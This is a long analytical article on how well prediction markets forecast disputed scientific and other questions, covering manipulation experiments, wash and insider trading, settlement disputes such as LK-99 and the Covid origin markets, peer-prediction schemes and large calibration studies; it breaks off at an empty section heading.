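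Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate betting markets on real elections. American politicians of the early twentieth century often bet on themselves to look like winners. The markets were large for their day, with nearly $211 million bet before the 1916 election, according to Fortune. Rhode and Strumpf also placed 15 bets of their own in two linked Iowa markets on the 2000 presidential election. They found little sign that anyone could shift prices for more than a short time. The historical cases are hard to judge, however, because nobody knows what the prices would have been without the manipulation.

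In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. They bought Yes until the price rose five points in one group, bought No until it fell five points in another, and did nothing in the third. Right after the trades, the average prices of the Yes and No groups were ten points further apart than they would otherwise have been. If other traders had completely undone the trades, that gap would have closed.

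| Time since the trade | Gap between the groups | Share of the shock undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days, markets still open | 5.9 points | 41% |

Most of the first month's correction came in the first week. After that, a price that was wrong for no reason mostly went uncorrected.

Prices recovered faster in busier markets. Within a week, the shock faded by 33% in markets with more traders than the median market and by 17% in the rest. It faded by 51% in markets where anyone had traded in the previous day and by 19% in the others. It faded by 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could check the price against an outside forecast, and by 23% for other questions. Only the difference for recent trading was statistically significant at the 5% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign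 these features at random, so other differences between the markets could explain the results.

Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than 200 points to move, and 200 points were then worth $2 in donations to charity. Under Manifold's pricing formula, if the right price is 50% and somebody spends $2 to push it to 55%, a trader who pushes it back can expect to gain about 10 cents.

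Rasooly and Rozzi ran a follow-up with real money, in 110 Manifold markets whose currency converted to dollars. They moved each price by four percentage points, at an average cost of $15.72. If the right price was 50%, a trader could expect to earn about 60 cents by correcting it. The shocks again partly faded. They seemed to fade faster than in the first experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, the reversal was 43% with real money and 51% with play money, so real money by itself made no visible difference.

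Rhode and Strumpf found so much less partly because 15 bets are too few to show very much. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that they needed 849 markets to be reasonably sure of detecting a three-point gap after a week. An effect that size could have lasted in the Iowa markets undetected.

The traders' knowledge also matters. In one of Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 traders hold opinions spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and an outsider pushes the price up by five points. The traders push back, but they run short of money they are willing to risk and reverse only about 40% of the increase. The price falls back further with more traders, or with traders who agree from the start. It doesn't fall back at all if the traders take the market price as their own best estimate.

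In Hanson's laboratory experiment, the clues determined the answer, and traders allowed for the people who were paid to push the price. Election traders have polls. A Manifold user who saw the price in an obscure market rise from 40% to 45% had neither clues nor polls, and might reasonably have supposed that the buyer knew something.

Scientific questions without a consensus are more like the obscure Manifold markets. Opinions differ widely, few people trade, and there is often no outside forecast to check against. Rasooly and Rozzi also left out contracts that would settle after 2025, because these are less typical of other platforms. They acknowledge that such contracts may be easier to manipulate, and many contracts on scientific breakthroughs settle that late. However, the trades Rasooly and Rozzi made were small enough to look plausible. A sudden jump of 30 points invites suspicion and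 might not last as well as the smaller price changes they caused.

### Trades with oneself

Wash trading, or buying from one's own second account, cost almost nothing on Polymarket while the platform charged no fees. Many users also hoped the company would reward active accounts with its own cryptocurrency.

A team at Columbia University that included Rajiv Sethi estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of Polymarket's volume over three years was probably wash trading, with a peak of nearly 60% in one week of December 2024. They looked for groups of accounts that rarely held a contract for long and traded mostly with similar accounts. This method catches schemes that Dubach's simpler test, which found 1% in the median market, would miss. The Columbia figure is also a share of total volume, which a few heavily faked markets can raise without changing the median. It is only an estimate, because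 accounts that trade quickly with one another may belong to different people.

The damage to people who read the prices is indirect. In Rasooly and Rozzi's data, the best sign that a market would correct an error was some trading in the previous day, but that sign is only useful if the trades are between different people. The number of traders is not much more reliable, because one person can open many accounts on Polymarket.

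### Trading on an unpublished result

Some people buy because they already know the answer. Scientific American reported that Norwegian officials investigated a surge of bets on María Corina Machado in the hours before she was announced as the winner of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. If the bettors had a leak, their trades made the price more accurate, but only a few hours before the public would hear the result anyway, and the people who sold them the contracts lost money. A study that used prices from the morning of the announcement would count this as good forecasting.

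Traders can be tempted to use inside knowledge even when they can win only points. In 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, insider trading on one such prediction market nearly revealed a public statement on the risks of AI before its release.

In science the insiders are laboratory staff. If a team has finished a replication and will publish in three weeks, a member who trades on the result now moves the price towards the truth three weeks early. Such early trading might have saved other laboratories some work on LK-99 in the summer of 2023.

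The harm falls on the outsiders, who lose money to insiders and learn to stay away. Adverse selection does this to market makers, and it can do it to specialists as well. Take a physicist who puts the chance of success at q, below the market price p, and considers buying No. Someone has to take the other side. If a share a of the people buying Yes know that the experiment succeeded, the physicist's advantage disappears once a reaches

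(p − q) / (1 − q)

Suppose a contract trades at 40% and a physicist puts the chance at 30%. The physicist should expect to lose money by betting against the event if there is more than a one in seven chance that the trader on the other side already knows it will happen. Even a physicist who has read every paper on the subject may therefore do better not to trade. If enough people reason this way, the price reflects less of what careful outsiders know for most of the contract's life, and then jumps when an insider trades.

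Insiders may not trade if the market is too small. Against an automated market maker using the LMSR, someone who is certain that the event will happen can make at most b × ln(1/p). With b = $100 and a price of 5%, the maximum is $300, a poor return for risking a job at a laboratory. Insiders can make more in big markets. A reader of Astral Codex Ten noted that someone who bet $32,000 just before the secret American operation that captured Nicolás Maduro had reportedly won over $400,000, which would mean buying at about 7 cents.

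That reader was worried that officials might change their policy advice to win a bet if there was enough money in the market, which would be worse than a leak. A laboratory can win a bet without changing any of its science, because it decides when to publish. Suppose a team has a finished proof in December, and a contract on a proof before the end of the year stands at 60%. The team could buy No at 40 cents, wait until January to publish and collect a dollar. Its trades would push the price down, towards the correct answer for the contract, but they would badly mislead anyone who read the price as the chance that a proof was near.

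## How a contract is settled when experts disagree

A contract pays according to what someone rules by a set date, so anyone who trades on a disputed claim has to forecast the ruling as well as the science. A laboratory can therefore win a bet by withholding a proof until that date has passed.

### The price of a ruling

There are two ways to get a Yes ruling. The claim can be true and the judge accepts it, or it can be false and the judge accepts it anyway. Ignoring the wait for payment, a contract is worth

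P(claim true) × P(Yes ruling if true) + P(claim false) × P(Yes ruling if false)

Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true, but checking it takes years, so experts have only a 30% chance of accepting it by the deadline even if it is true. If they would never accept a false claim, the contract is worth 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0, or 27% of its payout. If a newspaper reported that price as the chance that the claim is true, its figure would be 63 points too low, even though traders had priced the contract correctly.

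A contract on a claim that is 90% likely to be true and 30% likely to gain acceptance in time has a price of 27%, the same as one on a claim that is 30% likely to be true and 90% likely to gain acceptance in time. Changes in the price are ambiguous too. If a journal promises a quick decision and the first claim's chance of acceptance in time rises from 30% to 60%, the price of its contract doubles to 54%, even though no one has learned anything new about the claim.

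Mistaken rulings matter most for claims that are unlikely to be true. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, and judges would accept it 90% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false. The contract is then worth about 3.9% of its payout, and about three quarters of that value comes from the chance that judges accept a false claim.

### Waiting for consensus or a journal

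Manifold's *Will the alleged proof of P!=NP by Ke Xu and Guangyan Zhou* has a consensus clause, which makes payment depend on expert agreement. It pays Yes if a consensus emerges by 2050 that the proof is correct, or if a number of prominent complexity theorists call it correct. A public endorsement from Scott Aaronson or the mathematician Terence Tao is enough, unless it comes on 1 April. A Millennium Prize for Xu and Zhou is also enough, as is a lasting statement in Wikipedia's article that they have solved the problem.

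In May 2026 the price was 8%. The contract is about this proof, so a trader can be sure that P ≠ NP and still bet on No. Most traders seem to think the proof is wrong, but the market's creator has refused to settle it early on those grounds. The creator wrote that the question was about the consensus and that "we'll have to wait a million years to see".

Buying No at 92 returns less than 0.4% a year because it cannot pay out until 2050, so the 8% price of Yes is compatible with a chance of zero.

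An earlier deadline avoids that wait. Manifold's *Is there a temperature and pressure at which LK-99 is superconducting?* could settle Yes only on evidence strong enough to create a consensus among physicists, and was to settle No if none appeared by the end of 2024. It settled No, but that result doesn't show whether physicists had found that LK-99 never superconducts or nobody had checked. A moderator on a related market knew of no experiments at the low temperatures where superconductors typically work.

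Publication in a journal is easier to verify than agreement among experts, but journals sometimes publish papers that are wrong. Xu and Zhou's paper appeared in a journal in 2025, so a contract that required only peer-reviewed publication could have paid Yes on a proof that most traders reject.

For the Riemann hypothesis, the same kind of rule has the opposite fault. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* requires peer review, publication in a prestigious journal and recognition by leading experts. But *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reported that Alpöge released the proof as computer code with a four-page note and no paper. Once the Lean community had certified the proof, the first probability in the formula was close to 100%, and traders were left to bet on whether somebody would write a paper and get it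 published in a journal in time.

Another flaw in that contract was that one of its answers, "No proof", could never win. Traders put 75% on it in February 2026, but under the rules the market would resolve as N/A if no proof appeared, which on Manifold means that everyone gets their points back.

Some contracts accept much weaker evidence. One on Manifold, about whether OpenAI would find the first proof, counts preprints, white papers and posts on the company's blog. This gets traders paid sooner but raises the risk that the contract settles as Yes because of a false proof.

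A contract could also pay as soon as the Lean software accepts a proof, which would take days instead of years. Someone would still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the theorem people bet on. Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, on an alleged solution to another of the Clay Institute's problems, lists a bug in Lean as one possible outcome and counts the proof as correct only if mathematicians accept it.

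### A named body, a single person or a vote

Kalshi leaves the decision on its Millennium Prize contracts to the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a solution must appear in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must broadly accept it before a committee considers a prize. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010.

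Computer-checked proofs have not changed the Clay Mathematics Institute's approach so far. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, called the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance". But the institute expects the route to rigorous human understanding to be arduous, and it still values an "unhurried" evaluation.

If a journal publishes the Riemann proof in 2027, the institute therefore could not award the prize until 2029. An award before 2028 would require a solution published by the end of 2025, or a change in the rules. Yet prices on Kalshi implied a 13% chance of an award before 2028. The wait for payment could account for up to about nine percentage points of that. The rest came from traders who either expected the institute to change its rules or had not read them.

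The contract's wording could also cause a dispute after the institute awards a prize. Solflare reproduces a rule that requires a positive proof of the problem as originally stated and excludes a counterexample or disproof unless the contract specifically allows it. The institute would give its million-dollar prize for a proof of either answer to P versus NP. If somebody proved that P = NP, traders might disagree about whether that was a positive proof or a disproof.

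On Manifold, the person who opens a market usually settles it. The market *What is the highest temperature (K) at which LK-99 is a superconductor?* had no firm end date. Its creator was inactive, so a moderator settled it at zero kelvin, reasoning that nobody credible thought LK-99 was a superconductor. The creator then returned and objected, and the moderator reopened the market.

The creator wanted to wait until the answer was known. The moderator replied that this might never happen, since interest in LK-99 was low and laboratories seldom publish negative results. The moderator also argued that people can't trade properly if one side expects never to be paid for being right. The creator answered that anyone who buys a position accepts uncertainty about when it will settle, but eventually promised to settle if convinced that the correct price was known to within 0.1%.

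The same creator had been willing to settle, without further evidence, a market on whether LK-99 was a high-temperature superconductor. Laboratories had strong reasons to look for high-temperature superconductivity, so their silence was informative. They had much less reason to test whether LK-99 superconducts near absolute zero. The distinction is sensible, but a trader would have had to guess it from the creator's comments.

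Polymarket uses a vote. Polymarket's *Resolution* explains that anyone can propose an outcome and anyone can dispute it. After a second challenge, the decision goes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, whose votes count in proportion to their tokens. (A newer version of the system, which OpenZeppelin audited, can restrict who makes proposals.)

One such vote, in June 2026, was on whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May. According to The Defiant, the company completed a sale before the deadline but didn't disclose it until 1 June. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power went to No. A year-end contract on an experiment could also resolve to No if the team got its result in December but published it in January.

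Voters may also have money on the outcome. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA votes had decided over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the question, and in every case they voted the way they had bet. These votes may have been honest, because someone who reads the rules as favouring No will naturally bet on No and vote for it. The sample also doesn't show how often those voters changed the result. But on a scientific question, traders who would profit from a particular answer could be the ones deciding whether physicists had reached a consensus.

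### When the wording fails

In February 2026 traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on who would perform at the Super Bowl. The rapper Cardi B appeared briefly in the half-time show, dancing and mouthing the words without a microphone. Kalshi's rulebook excluded people who danced or appeared on stage without singing or playing an instrument, according to the law firm Steptoe, but nobody could tell whether she had sung.

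Polymarket ruled Yes on whether Cardi B performed at the Super Bowl. Kalshi used a clause for cases its rules didn't cover and settled at the last price before trading stopped, which was 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. Cohen (2026) reported in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* that the market had attracted $47.3 million in bets across all the performers. One holder of Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and asked for $3,700.

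Someone with 20 No contracts received $14.80, regardless of what they had paid or whether Cardi B sang. A trader who had bought them at 50 cents each made $4.80, and one who had bought them at 90 cents each lost $3.20.

Traders have less reason to correct a price if the exchange might settle the contract at the last traded price. Suppose a contract trades at 26% and a trader is confident it is worth 60%. With a normal ruling, buying Yes earns an expected 34 cents. If there is a 50% chance that the exchange will settle at the last price, and that price stays near 26, the expected profit falls to 17 cents. If everyone is certain that the exchange will use the last price, the payout no longer depends on the event.

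A word such as "replicate" or "demonstrate" can be as hard to define as "perform". In June 2026 a $345 million Polymarket contract on peace with Iran was stuck because traders could not agree on what "permanent" meant, according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). Betting more money on a vague question doesn't make the wording clearer, and it gives people more reason to dispute it.

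### The origin of Covid-19

Manifold's market *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* may never settle. Its creator, who has promised not to bet in it, will resolve it only when more than 98% confident of the answer and when no further evidence seems likely to appear soon. The creator expects this to take many years and a scientific consensus. If that never happens, the market will stay open indefinitely and be missing from any study that compares prices with outcomes.

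About 2,200 people have traded in the market. The price for a laboratory origin was 72% at one point, according to *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, which described an offer by a group called Rootclaim to stake $100,000 on a debate. Peter Miller took the bet, argued for a natural origin and won. The price fell 13 points around the release of the debate and 12 points around Astral Codex Ten's article about it. It was 52% in April 2025 and 25% a year later.

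Markets on the origin of COVID-19 gave different probabilities. In December 2024, the laboratory answers in Manifold's *Where did COVID-19 come from* added up to about 44%, the same as transfer at a wet market. A Manifold page from April 2025 listed the main market at 52% and another, "Covid a lab leak?", at 60%. The page also listed a 59% chance that anyone will ever know the origin.

Unlike in the contracts with deadlines, neither side wins by default here, which removes the bias towards No but introduces another. Only a definite answer pays, so a trader who holds until settlement should consider how likely a laboratory origin is among the cases where the truth comes out. Suppose the two origins are equally likely, but investigators would find proof 20% of the time if the virus came from a laboratory and 40% of the time if it came from animals. A laboratory origin would account for only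 a third of the settled cases, so the contract would be worth 33% instead of 50%. If proof of a leak were easier to find than proof of an animal origin, the price would overstate the probability of a leak.

People could also forecast the market's price. In Metaculus' *Will the Manifold market "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?"* (2025), 847 forecasters predicted whether the price would be above 68% or below 28% for most of the last week of 2025. Metaculus later annulled the question.

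### Paying people for agreeing with each other

Even if nobody will ever know the answer, organisers can compare forecasters with one another. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Did COVID-19 originate in a lab in Wuhan, China?* (2021) tried this with a pair of questions. The first was unscored and asked people what they honestly believed. The second was scored and asked them to predict the crowd's answer to the first on 1 October 2021. The crowd's final estimate of the probability of a laboratory origin was 35%. The organisers acknowledged that people could raise their scores by giving false answers to the first question, and asked them not to.

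*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes. The simplest pays two people if their answers match. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other person probably doesn't know the species.

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is designed to make it worthwhile to report an unusual opinion. Suppose two referees judge a paper. Both know that 20% of papers are good, and that a referee likes 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A referee who likes this paper should estimate a 43% chance that the other likes it too, while one who dislikes it should estimate a 24% chance that the other likes it.

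Under peer prediction, the organiser turns a referee's answer of "like" into a forecast that the other referee has a 43% chance of liking the paper, and "dislike" into a forecast of 24%. The organiser then scores the forecast against the other referee's answer. Honesty gives the best expected score as long as the other referee is honest. If the organiser paid for matching answers instead, a referee who liked the paper would do better to lie, because the other referee probably dislikes it.

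However, referees can earn more by lying together than by being honest. In this example, two honest referees get an average Brier score of 0.20, where lower is better. If they agree to say they dislike every paper, they score 0.06. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, in the settings it covers, organisers can set the payments so that honesty pays more than any other stable arrangement.

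Experiments have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues tested a simple version of peer prediction in 2014, and players quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. Players who received a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann notes that the test favoured the flat fee, because players only had to pass on a signal they had been given, whereas a real forecaster has to do research.

Karger and colleagues had better results in 2021 with reciprocal scoring, the method behind RAND's pair of questions. They gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Those whose pay depended on predicting superforecasters' answers were more accurate than those with no incentive, and not significantly less accurate than those scored on the real outcomes. But the superforecasters were also scored on outcomes, so trying to match them was a good way to be accurate. Two groups of amateurs trying to match each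 other might do worse.

In another experiment, by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants had to pick the correct box out of two and could do extra unpaid work for a clue. Those who bet on other people's answers did more of this work than those without such an incentive, but less than those who bet on the correct box. Lehmann considers the evidence for these schemes too sparse and weak to recommend using them in science or policy yet.

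### Self-resolving markets

A self-resolving market pays traders according to its own later forecasts. In the version by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, people arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, r, then takes the place of the truth. Someone who moved the forecast from q₀ to q receives

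b × [r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

This is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), except that a Yes contract pays r dollars, where r is the last forecast, instead of $1 or nothing. With the liquidity parameter b set to $100, a person who raises the forecast from 40% to 60% gains $24 if the last forecast is 80% and loses $16 if it is 30%.

The last few forecasters get a flat fee. Without this rule, someone near the end could profit by misleading the final forecaster, who reads every earlier forecast. Earlier forecasters have less influence on the final one because the people in between add their own information.

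Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest and expects honesty. They also showed that nobody earns anything if everyone repeats the same number, which removes the main attraction of collusion in peer prediction.

The proof assumes that everyone is rational, is indifferent to risk, and starts from the same beliefs about the question and about how evidence bears on it. It also assumes that different evidence always leads to different forecasts, that each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's given the true answer, and that everyone knows something but not too much.

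Scientific disputes often fail to meet these conditions, because experts interpret the same evidence differently and traders share their sources. Srinivasan and colleagues left experimental tests of their design to future work.

Simpler versions have some experimental support. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, ran otherwise identical markets with and without outside settlement and found that their average accuracy was practically equivalent. Lehmann objects that a market whose contracts pay its own closing price is a bubble, since nothing outside the market gives the contracts a value. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks people may report honestly anyway, because they generally prefer to tell the truth and have no obviously better strategy.

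Organisers of markets on a large replication project in psychology once settled the contracts at the final market prices because the replications were taking too long, and no participant objected. Lehmann points out that people had traded expecting real results to decide the payments, so this is not evidence that self-resolving markets work.

The most serious objection is that these schemes reward agreement instead of truth. Suppose a specialist puts the chance of a claim at 5% but expects the last forecaster to say 30%. The specialist can expect to earn the most by reporting 30%. In the model this conflict disappears, because later forecasters can work out the specialist's evidence from the 5% report and change their own forecasts. In practice they may not recognise the specialist's expertise, or may not believe the report. Forecasters could also manipulate the result. If a tenth of them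 want to push it one way, there is about a one in ten chance that one of them comes last and sets everyone else's pay. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest averaging several late forecasts, which would reduce any one person's influence.

Where checking is possible but expensive, organisers can check only some of the answers. They could ask about ten findings, choose one at random to replicate and pay everyone according to the result. Forecasters don't know which finding will count, so they have reason to be honest about all ten. This can't be done for the origin of Covid-19, because there is only one case and no experiment to repeat.

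## What large samples show about accuracy, trading volume and subject

Researchers have now compared the earlier prices of settled contracts with their outcomes, for hundreds of thousands of contracts at a time. Samples this large can show how often prices are wrong, which a single case such as LK-99 cannot.

### A million forecasts

In October 2026, *PNAS* published a study by Justin Dickerson and colleagues, a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University. They tested 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years, twelve subject areas and horizons from a few hours to several years. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, the main result quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). This held on all four platforms and in many of the subject areas.

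For science, the subjects on which the platforms are inaccurate matter more than the overall average. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events involving elections. These opposite errors partly cancel out, so the platforms can look more accurate on average than they are on individual subjects.

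Technology is the closest of these areas to contracts on superconductors, quantum computers and AI mathematics. The result suggests that prices for such contracts are more often too high than too low. LK-99 fits this pattern, and so does the fact that the wait for payment tends to raise the price of contracts with deadlines. But "technology" can cover anything from a phone launch to a quantum computer, so the category's average error is a poor guide to how far to adjust any one price.

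The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious and includes a warning that the platforms do not provide certainty about individual events. The preprint's claim was based on the finding that forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, before most of the relevant information had appeared. Accuracy kept improving after that, mainly because forecasters got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

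### What calibration leaves out

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, thinks calibration is "kind of a dumb standard". *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives the example of a sports league without draws, where exactly half of all results are wins. A market that gives every team a 50% chance in every game is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns anything from it. It would be slightly less well calibrated but far more useful if it gave one team a 100% chance in each game and was wrong in 1% of games.

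The Brier score separates the two. Sort the forecasts into groups with the same price. Let p_k be the price in group k, o_k the share of events in that group that happened, and o the share that happened overall. Then

Brier score = average of (p_k − o_k)² − average of (o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

where each forecast counts equally in the averages. The first term measures calibration error. The second measures discrimination, which lowers the score. The third depends only on the questions and is largest when half of the events happen.

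| | Every team at 50% | Certain winner, wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.2401 |
| Uncertainty of the questions | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The third term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across subjects. In the Kalshi data behind *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, 24.0% of weather contracts and 41.3% of sports contracts settled Yes. Someone who knew only those two numbers could price every weather contract at 24% and score 0.182, then price every sports contract at 41.3% and score 0.242. The weather forecasts would look better, even though the forecaster knew no more about weather than about sports.

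This makes early calibration less impressive. People who know roughly how often similar events happen can be calibrated on the first day, before anyone knows which of the events will happen. Early prices are also the ones a laboratory needs when deciding whether to spend money on a disputed claim, and at that stage the difficult part is telling good claims from bad.

In Decker's comparisons of Brier scores, prediction markets consistently beat every other kind of forecast except sports betting, which is also a market. On geopolitical questions, they also beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's system for forecasting combat deaths. Decker can't say how much information the markets add, because nobody knows which forecasts people would have used without them.

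Traders in weather markets can be right about the most likely temperature and still be too sure of it. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, found that Kalshi's prices gave a better estimate than the best single public forecast in six of seven American cities, with a typical error about 10% smaller overall. However, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* finds that Kalshi's weather prices are too extreme in a market's last two days.

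### Subject and size of trade

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. It measures calibration with the slope described earlier, which is above 1 when prices are too close to 50% and below 1 when they are too extreme. These are its results for Kalshi:

| Subject | 12 to 24 hours before settlement | More than a month before | Trades of one contract | Trades of over 100 contracts |
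|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.73 | 1.19 | 1.74 |
| Sport | 1.05 | 1.74 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.36 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.37 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The same price can therefore correspond to different probabilities depending on the subject. In a separate check that didn't assume a slope, contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and about 69% of the time in weather.

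Trade size made a clear difference only in politics. If prices have no general tilt towards Yes or No, a 70-cent price on Kalshi corresponds to a 73% chance in a one-contract trade and an 81% chance in a trade of over 100 contracts. Prices in the larger trades were therefore less accurate, whereas standard theory predicts that they will be more accurate, since people who know more should bet more. The Kalshi gap remains after a check for trades bunched in a few events, but the equivalent gap on Polymarket does not hold up when the analysis allows for many trades belonging to the same contract.

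The table is not reliable enough to correct individual prices, because about half of the variation in the slopes is noise, by the study's cautious estimate. The table also has no category for science or health. On Polymarket, 42.5% of contracts were classed as "Other", which mixes technology launches with celebrities and internet memes, and the study made no separate estimate for any of them. Trading volume is even more concentrated in a few subjects than the number of contracts is. Sport, politics and cryptocurrency made up 92.4% of Polymarket's trading from January 2024 to March 2026, and the next twelve subjects together made up 6%.

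### Are thin markets less accurate?

That last count comes from Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026), in *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, who also compared busy markets with quieter ones. They took Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets by volume and ranked them by money traded, number of transactions and number of accounts. The top quarter on the average of these rankings counted as "high attention". They then checked how far the price had been from the outcome, 0 or 100%, a week before settlement. This was possible for 679 markets. Combining the groups they report gives the following:

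| | High attention | Low attention |
|---|---|---|
| Markets | 171 | 508 |
| Price more than 25 points from the outcome a week before | 19 (11%) | 145 (29%) |
| Average distance a week before | 8 points | 18 points |
| Average distance a day before | 5 points | 10 points |

Mancino and colleagues call a market "well-calibrated" if its price was within 25 points of the outcome, and by this measure the quieter markets appear about half as accurate as the busy ones. But the test measures distance from the outcome rather than calibration. A market at 70% always fails it, because that price is at least 30 points from either outcome. If a price p is exactly right, its average distance from the outcome is 2p(1 − p), which is 42 points at a price of 70% and 9.5 points at 5%. The busy markets may have done better simply because more of their questions were almost decided a week before the end.

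Some of the 19 busy markets that failed may have been priced reasonably. The largest, on whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election, stood at 66.7% a week before he won, which is not a serious error in a close race. Four contracts on that election account for 79% of the money in the 19 markets. Another of the 19, on Ali Khamenei losing power in Iran by 28 February, stood at 1.9% a week before it paid out. That price may have been badly wrong, but events with a 1.9% chance sometimes happen.

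Mancino and colleagues warn that their results apply to deep markets, not to Polymarket as a whole. Even their "low attention" markets averaged $5.8 million in trading, more than 600 times the total for Kalshi's busiest FrontierMath contract by June. Polymarket had over 620,000 markets in the period, and the study covered less than 0.2% of them.

For the 2024 national presidential race, Crane and Strumpf scored four markets without tight betting limits between 0.166 and 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for models based on polls (lower is better). In all seven battleground states, Kalshi also beat the models that published state forecasts, and it beat FiveThirtyEight and The Economist in 19 Senate races. But FiveThirtyEight's model beat Kalshi in the 24 House districts mentioned earlier. Those contracts drew about $10,000 each, much like the FrontierMath contracts, and betting on the model's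 forecasts against Kalshi's prices would have made money.

This is the most direct evidence that thin markets do worse, but it comes from one set of 24 contracts. Kalshi opened them six days before the election, so trading was brief as well as thin. All 24 seats were decided on the same night, and a swing towards one party would have affected many of them together. The markets' lead elsewhere also rests on few independent events. A constant price of 59% for Trump would score about 0.166 on the national race and a constant price of 51% would score about 0.241, so the lead there reflects a difference of eight percentage points on a single event. Trump also won all seven battleground states, so those results amount to fewer than seven independent tests.

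Other evidence doesn't suggest that thin markets are less accurate. Decker found no systematic tendency for markets with more money in them to be more accurate. In *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), which covers 1.3 million markets, those with wider bid-ask spreads even had smaller forecast errors. The paper attributes this to niche markets attracting specialists and few noise traders, which would be good news for science. But low contract prices may explain it instead. In Dubach's data, spreads were widest relative to price on contracts below 10 cents. Most of those settle No, so their prices end up close to the outcome whether or not specialists trade them.

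### PredictIt's 93%

The best-known evidence against large markets comes from Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University, who studied about 2,500 political markets, with $2.5 billion in trading, over the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports accuracy of 93% for PredictIt, 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket. PredictIt had far less money in it and capped each person's bets. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) takes the ranking as evidence that the market with the most public authority was the least reliable.

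The percentages don't show which exchange's prices were more accurate. They are the share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance, which for a Yes-or-No contract means the price was on the right side of 50%. A perfectly calibrated exchange would score 93% if all its prices were 7%, and 67% if all its prices were 33%. An exchange can therefore raise its score by listing more candidates who have no chance of winning. Clinton and Huang also calculated Brier scores, but those too depend on which questions each exchange listed.

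Jack Such, who handles press relations for Kalshi, objected that the right measure is calibration, by which Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate". He is right that a 70% forecast should be on the wrong side three times in ten. But a market that puts every team at 50% would also score perfectly on calibration. A fair comparison needs the same questions on the same days. Crane and Strumpf compared markets this way for the national race, and PredictIt scored 0.219, worse than the markets without such limits. This comparison again covers a single event, and a steady price of about 53% for the winner would produce the same score of 0.219.

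Clinton replied that the paper wasn't really about accuracy. To him, the important findings were that the three exchanges priced the same outcome differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. If traders on all three had been reacting to the same political news, the prices should have moved together. He thinks traders were reacting to one another instead.

This criticism is more serious than the ranking and concerns some of the busiest prediction markets ever, but part of the evidence for it is weak. DL News reports that 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets showed negative serial correlation, meaning that a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. If that count includes even the slightest negative correlation, about half of the markets would show it by chance.

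### Why volume and accuracy are hard to connect

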